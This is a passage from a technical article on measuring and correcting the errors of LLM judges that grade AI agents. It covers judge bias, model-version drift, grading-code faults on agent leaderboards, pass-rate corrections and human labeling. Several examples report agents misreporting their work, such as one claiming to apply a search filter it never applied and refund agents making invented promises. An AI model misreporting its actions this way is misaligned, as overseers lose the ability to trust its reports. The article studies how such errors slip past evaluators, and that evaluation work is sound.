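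$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}.$$

If a judge scores work 10 points too low on average, and its scores for the same work have a standard deviation of 6 points, its typical error is 11.7 points with one grading and 10.2 with the average of nine. Without the bias, averaging nine gradings would reduce the typical error from 6 points to 2.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this kind of bias on 977 Brazilian exam essays, which 12 judges scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 189 points below the human scores, and Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above. The two judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores. Sunkavalli concludes that running such judges repeatedly "sharpens a biased estimate."

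A more consistent judge can be less accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the same score in repeated gradings 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but its scores agreed less with human ratings. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. Similarly, Im's judge on τ²-bench repeated 98.2% of its verdicts but passed nearly every run that the end-state check failed.

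Mohammadi also tried a majority vote of three on the simulated refund desk. It caught 84% of the faulty runs, compared with 86% for the single judge. Voting didn't help catch the invented promises, most of which the single judge had missed.

### When the judge model changes

Providers sometimes change the model behind a name, so the same request can reach a different judge a few months later. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score changed in every case. The smallest change was a 19-point drop from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, and the largest was a 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A school that switched judges between two years could mistake that drop for a decline in its students' writing.

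Requesting a specific model version prevents the provider from silently switching to another, but only while the provider offers that version. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study, so it graded the Portuguese essays but not the English ones.

Regrading a fixed set of work can show whether a new version grades differently. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays with both models would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point change would take about 100 essays. A developer of a refund judge could keep a set of graded runs, including the reordered, pay-first and other-tool candidates, and regrade it after every update. This set would probably have to be larger, because accept-or-reject verdicts carry less information than scores out of 1,000.

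### Changes in the surrounding code

The program that runs the model can also affect the judge's verdicts. Mohammadi's reply-only judge first flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with faults that leave the reply unchanged. With the same prompt and a newer version of the program, it flagged 20% to 26%.

The code around a grader decides when it runs, what it reads and how its result is stored. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked this code for two public leaderboards using their published files, without running an agent or calling a model. The graders were ordinary programs, not LLM judges, but LLM judges rely on similar code and could suffer from the same errors Liu found.

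The HAL leaderboard compares two agent designs on τ-bench's airline tasks: Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and Generalist, which is meant for any task. Nine models ran under both designs. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist succeeded 30% of the time, 13 percentage points below Tool-Calling, which made general-purpose agents look much worse.

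τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without waiting for a reply. The grader then never ran, and HAL stored the run as a failure. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

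Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and graded the missing runs under τ-bench's rule. Generalist's success rate rose to 43%, closing its 13-point gap with Tool-Calling. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, which τ-bench passes whenever the database is unchanged. Some of that credit may be undeserved, but Tool-Calling had benefited from the same rule. On tasks that require changing the database, Generalist rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change.

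Another fault in HAL's files could mislead an LLM judge. The grader carries out the reference actions to work out the correct final state, and the software added these to the list of the agent's own actions. Liu found reference actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls but the list contained the complete reference solution, so a judge comparing the two would find a perfect match.

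HAL's maintainers confirmed these errors, along with one that had doubled the reported cost of many runs. They added warnings to the leaderboard within five weeks but left the archived scores unchanged.

The other leaderboard, for τ²-bench, lets users regrade saved runs with newer code. Liu measured what three such changes did to the scores.

| Tasks | What changed in the grading | Effect on saved runs |
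|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced corrections | Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The program misread the type of agent in four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking corrections were right, but they made old and new scores impossible to compare. In the telecom case, the program rebuilt the test environment without the simulated user's tools, so many recorded actions failed on replay, but the program still printed a score for each file.

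With an LLM judge, a likely place for such a fault is the parser, the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's text. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the parser couldn't read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, and the later experiments forced the judge to use a fixed format. At that rate, if a leaderboard counted unreadable verdicts as rejections, an agent whose solutions the judge accepted 80% of the time would score about 61%.

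Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader graded, marking who performed each recorded action, and naming the version of the grading code that produced each score. Liu also recommends that the leaderboard publish the old and new results together after any regrading.

### What to record

Benchmark papers often omit such details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it and its public code disclosed five kinds of information. The table shows the averages.

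| Information | Agent benchmarks (8) | Single-answer benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark and grader, and tasks used | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agent's tools, instructions and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Overall** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the agent papers gave an identifier that fixes the exact software environment. Several instead gave a version label, which the maintainers can later attach to different software. The extra field for agents slightly raises the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers it. One person scored all the papers, and several scores were close calls, so small differences mean little.

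Their template for reporting a run has a field for the grader's version, but repeating an LLM judge's verdict takes more information:

- **Model version:** the exact name and version, the hosting provider and the date
- **Prompt:** the full text, including the rubric, any examples and the candidate's work exactly as the judge received it
- **Reference:** the exact reference solution, with any later corrections
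- **Settings:** the temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, number of votes and rule for combining them
- **Parser:** the code that reads the verdict, and what it does with missing or unreadable ones
- **Raw verdicts:** everything the judge wrote, for every vote

Anyone who has the judge's raw verdicts can correct a parser error or try another voting rule without calling the judge again. The verdicts become more important when the provider withdraws the model, because nobody can then rerun the original judge.

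## Measuring a judge's errors and correcting the scores

People have to grade some of the runs a judge has scored to find out how often it is wrong, because even a complete record of its verdicts doesn't show this. Their labels show how often the judge makes each kind of error, and a developer can use those error rates to correct an agent's measured success rate.

### Choosing and labeling the test cases

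A developer needs two sets of labeled runs. The first is a random sample of real runs, which shows how often the judge errs in ordinary use but contains few difficult cases. If 90% of refund runs are correct, a sample of 200 has about 20 wrong ones, and perhaps none in which the agent paid first. The second set should therefore contain deliberately chosen hard cases. These include valid alternatives, such as the reordered and other-tool candidates, and near misses, such as the pay-first candidate. Error rates from the hard cases can help improve the judge but shouldn't be used to correct scores, because ordinary runs are easier to grade.

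*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a similar pair of sets at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Its 21 judges look for rare failures, and at first only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The company softened the rubrics, chose a model for each judge, and flagged an output only if the judge failed it in every repeated run. One synthetic set measured how often the judges raised flags, and another tested whether they still caught egregious failures. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges caught every egregious failure in the second set. But requiring a unanimous verdict also makes it easier for subtle failures to pass, and a set of egregious failures can't measure how many do.

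Two people should label each run independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and then discuss their disagreements. It also helps if they decide from the shop's rules before reading the reference solution, since the reference could influence them in the same way as the judge.

The developer should set some labeled runs aside and use them only to test the finished judge. If the developer rewrites the prompt until the judge gets a set of runs right, its accuracy on those runs will overstate its accuracy on new ones. All runs of the same task should stay on the same side of this split.

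### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) followed much of this procedure for web agents. Agents built on four models attempted tasks from five benchmarks, producing 1,302 runs. Six experts recorded whether each run achieved its goal, caused side effects or repeated itself without making progress. The researchers split the runs by task, with 196 for development and 1,106 for testing. A second expert labeled one agent's runs on WebArena and agreed with the original labels about success 89.3% of the time, which is a rough guide to how much agreement to expect from a good judge.

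The researchers tested 12 judges, none of which had a reference solution. None reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own programs had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of successful runs. The table compares the programs with a GPT-4o judge on WebArena, using counts calculated from the reported percentages.

| Grader | Correct runs accepted (of 119) | Wrong runs accepted (of 191) |
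|---|---|---|
| WebArena's programs | 64 (54%) | 17 (9%) |
| GPT-4o judge | 106 (89%) | 45 (24%) |

The programs rejected nearly half of the correct runs, often over wording. One required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the name in a full sentence. The judges often erred by accepting the agent's own account. In one run, the agent claimed to have applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it when it had only put the box in the cart.

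These judges are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often current models err. The design is still worth copying because it measures both kinds of error on the same runs.

### Counsel and a newer test

*Counsel* tests whether a judge's criticisms of individual steps are right. Its judges read trajectories from τ-bench and DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, without seeing later steps or a reference solution. Three professional data scientists then reviewed all 1,131 criticisms from 225 trajectories, taking 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory. All three labeled a first batch of 15 trajectories, and their agreement was good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78).

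| Judge | Criticisms | Right step and reason | Right step, poor reason | No error in that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) |

*Counsel* reports that its strongest judge's agreement with people was about 88% on location and 65% on reasoning, slightly higher than the figures these totals give for any judge. About a quarter of the criticisms identified a faulty step but explained the fault badly. A test that only compares verdicts would count these as successes, although the explanations could mislead a developer trying to fix the agent.

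Qwen3 has the best percentages, but it found only 216 faulty steps, while GPT-OSS with high effort found 362. A developer who chose a judge by precision alone would pick Qwen3, which misses more faulty steps. *Counsel* can't show how many faults no judge caught, because its reviewers assessed only the steps that a judge had flagged.

Apollo Research (2026) avoided this problem by inserting known failures into coding agents' sessions. It evaluated judges on 2,904 trajectories and found that the judges differed systematically in severity. With the same rubrics, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus. A developer who sends every run above a certain severity score to a person therefore needs to check that threshold whenever the judge model changes.

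### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's errors change an agent's average score in a predictable way. Let *θ* be the agent's true success rate, *a* the share of correct runs that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong runs that it rejects. (In the earlier leniency formulas, *b* was the share of wrong answers accepted.) The judge passes correct runs at rate *a* and wrong runs at rate 1 − *b*, so the observed pass rate *p* is

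$$p = \theta a + (1-\theta)(1-b) = \theta(a+b-1) + (1-b).$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+b-1}{a+b-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. Suppose a refund judge accepts 90% of correct runs, rejects 80% of wrong ones, and passes 55% of an agent's runs. The agent's true success rate is

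$$\frac{0.55+0.80-1}{0.90+0.80-1} = \frac{0.35}{0.70} = 50\%.$$

Counting runs confirms this. Of 1,000 runs, 500 are correct. The judge accepts 450 of the correct runs and 100 of the wrong ones, for a total of 550.

The uncorrected score is too high for weak agents, because they fail more often and so give the judge more wrong solutions to accept, and too low for strong ones. With these error rates, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out for an agent that succeeds 67% of the time. For the GPT-4o judge on WebArena, they would cancel out at 68%. All four agents were below that level, and the judge overrated them all.

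The denominator, *a* + *b* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. According to the rule from Collot and colleagues described earlier, the measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by *J*. Dividing by *J* restores the true gap but magnifies any error in the numerator. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET research center at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs. The judges recognized over 96% of the correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the wrong ones. At 96% and 25%, *J* is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate grows to almost five points after correction.

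### When two agents need different corrections

The correction works only if *a* and *b* are right for the agent being graded. Suppose another agent also succeeds 50% of the time but often uses methods that aren't in the reference. The judge still rejects 80% of its wrong runs but accepts only 75% of its correct ones. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge passes 375 correct ones and 100 wrong ones.

| | Agent with familiar methods | Agent with unfamiliar methods |
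|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Observed pass rate | 55% | 47.5% |
| Corrected with the first agent's error rates | 50% | 39.3% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 50% |

Correcting both agents' scores with the judge's error rates on the first agent widens the false gap between them from 7.5 points to 10.7. This is a real risk with a reference-based judge, because agents differ in how often their correct solutions resemble the reference.

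The results from WebArena show a similar problem. The table corrects the GPT-4o judge's scores with the error rates for all four agents combined.

| Agent | Success rate according to experts | Judge's pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 50% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33% | 53% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 28% | 6% |

The correction gets the average right, but it makes Llama's score much less accurate and leaves Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, contrary to the experts' labels. The combined error rates don't fit each agent well. With fewer than 80 runs per agent, part of the mismatch may be due to chance.

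Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
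| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

With shared error rates, the method indicates with high confidence that the worse model is far better. Separate error rates avoid this mistake, but *J* is so low for Gemma that the result is useless.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model and comparing the values. A large difference rules out sharing the error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two values of *J* differed by less than the margin of error, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

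### How many labels are enough

The error rates come from a limited number of labeled runs, so they are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_1}}{(a+b-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs the judge grades, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of wrong and correct runs in the labeled set. The first term in the numerator is the uncertainty from grading only *n* runs, and the other two are the uncertainty in *b* and *a*. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate.

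The table applies this formula to the first refund agent. Half of the labeled runs are correct and half are wrong.

| Runs graded by the judge | Labeled runs | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 50% ± 10.8 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50% ± 10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 50% ± 6.6 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 50% ± 5.1 points |

Grading ten times as many runs hardly narrows the corrected interval if the developer has only 100 labels. An interval that ignores the judge's errors is much narrower, at 55% ± 3.1 points for 1,000 runs, but it doesn't contain the true rate of 50%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

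Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but it is a poor guide for most agents. The judge in the example passes 30% of runs and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, so the corrected success rate is zero. The part of the interval below zero is cut off, which makes the interval narrower.

The best mix of correct and wrong runs to label depends on the judge and the agent. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each first, then using the judge's error rates on those runs to decide how many more of each to label. For the refund judge, their rule gives about 54 wrong and 46 correct runs out of 100 if the observed pass rate is 55%, and about 26 wrong and 74 correct if it is 80%.

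People usually don't know which runs are wrong until they label them. If they look for wrong runs mainly among those the judge rejected, they miss many of the wrong runs it accepted, which distorts the error rates. If people label every rejected run but only a tenth of the accepted ones, each accepted run in the sample should count ten times.

The same human labels could be used without a judge. If experts grade 100 randomly chosen runs and pass half, the estimate is 50% ± 9.8 points, slightly more precise than the corrected judge with 1,000 runs. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong work has to be right about 85% of the time before the correction is more precise than human labels alone, even in the best case for the judge, when the agent succeeds half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences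 between chatbot answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels directly and adjusts them with the judge's verdicts. In one version, called PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labeled}}),$$

where *Ȳ* is the success rate in the human-labeled sample, *p̂*<sub>labeled</sub> is the judge's pass rate on that sample, and *p̂*<sub>all</sub> is its pass rate on a much larger set of runs. The number *λ* controls how much weight the judge gets.

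Suppose experts label 200 runs by the agent that uses unfamiliar methods and pass 52%. The judge passes 49% of those 200 runs and 47.5% of 1,000 others, which suggests that the labeled sample happened to contain slightly too many successes. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate is 52 + 0.5 × (47.5 − 49), or 51.25%. The judge's tendency to reject unfamiliar methods doesn't bias the estimate here, because it lowers both of the judge's pass rates by about the same amount.

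The method sets *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate is close to the average of the human labels. For the first refund agent, with 100 randomly chosen labels and 1,000 other runs graded by the judge, the margin would be about ±7.3 points, compared with ±9.8 for the labels alone and ±10.8 for the pass-rate correction.

PPI++ did better than the other methods in Fiedler's biology test, but it still overestimated the gap between the models. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises making weaker claims and not looking for the method that gives the most favorable result.

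PPI++ needs separate labels for each agent, taken from a representative sample of that agent's runs. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labeled runs have a different success rate from the new ones, as they might if the labels are a few months old. The pass-rate correction remains valid in that case if *a* and *b* haven't changed. The correction is therefore better for tracking one agent as its tasks get easier or harder, while PPI++ is better for comparing agents that work in different ways.

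AICET used a regression to estimate each judge's bias from a small amount of human-labeled data. The regression measured models' quality more accurately than majority votes and other combinations of judges, even with the smallest amount of labeled data tested. This makes sense if most of the judges accept the same wrong work, because a majority vote would then accept it too.

A report on an agent's performance should give the raw pass rate, the corrected pass rate, and the correction method. Fiedler also recommends publishing the judge's two error rates and *J* with confidence intervals, the size of the labeled set, whether the compared agents share that set, and which sources of randomness the intervals account for.

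### Google's audit method

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes a three-part method for auditing judges that Google outlined in October 2026:

- Grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa.
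- Use several judges. A separate judge should score each criterion, and at least two different models should grade the same output.

The comparison with experts matters most because the other two checks can't show whether a verdict is right. Large swings don't always mean the rubric is at fault, since the rounding effects described earlier can also cause them.

Google suggests that comparing models can reveal a drop in evaluation quality without immediate human review. Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right. In the Amazon article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This advice applies especially to judges that share a reference.

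A developer who follows Google's method should also report *a* and *b* for each agent, to show whether the judge treats one agent's methods unfairly. These rates are easier to calculate with yes-or-no verdicts. Another Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, recommends such verdicts because models and people tend to give middling or inflated numerical scores.

### When to use a test or an end-state check

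A corrected pass rate describes a group of runs and can't show which individual verdicts are wrong. With *b* = 0.80, the refund judge would accept one in five wrong runs. Before an agent moves money, deletes files or changes an account, a program should therefore check every condition that a programmer can state exactly. For example, it can verify the amount and the account number, and block any payment that wasn't preceded by a successful identity check.

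Tests are also better when two agents have similar scores. If the corrected scores are 52% and 48%, each with a margin of error of 10 points, they don't establish which agent is better, and having the judge grade thousands more runs won't help much. A developer can compare the agents on tasks with checkable results or pay for more human labels.

Training an agent on a judge's verdicts is also risky because the judge may accept failed runs. Lù and colleagues point out that when 30% of the accepted runs are failures, the agent learns from those failures as if they were successes. Where end-state checks exist, it is better to train on them, along with checks on any steps that have to happen in a certain order.

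However, tests also need validation against human labels. On WebArena, *J* was 0.66 for the GPT-4o judge but 0.45 for the benchmark's programs, because the programs rejected many correct runs. The advantage of a program is that a developer who finds such an error can usually correct the rule and rerun the program on every saved run.

An LLM judge is often the only practical grader besides a person for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply to an upset customer is clear and polite. One wrong verdict usually does little harm, and regular human labels can show whether the judge's average score is still reliable.
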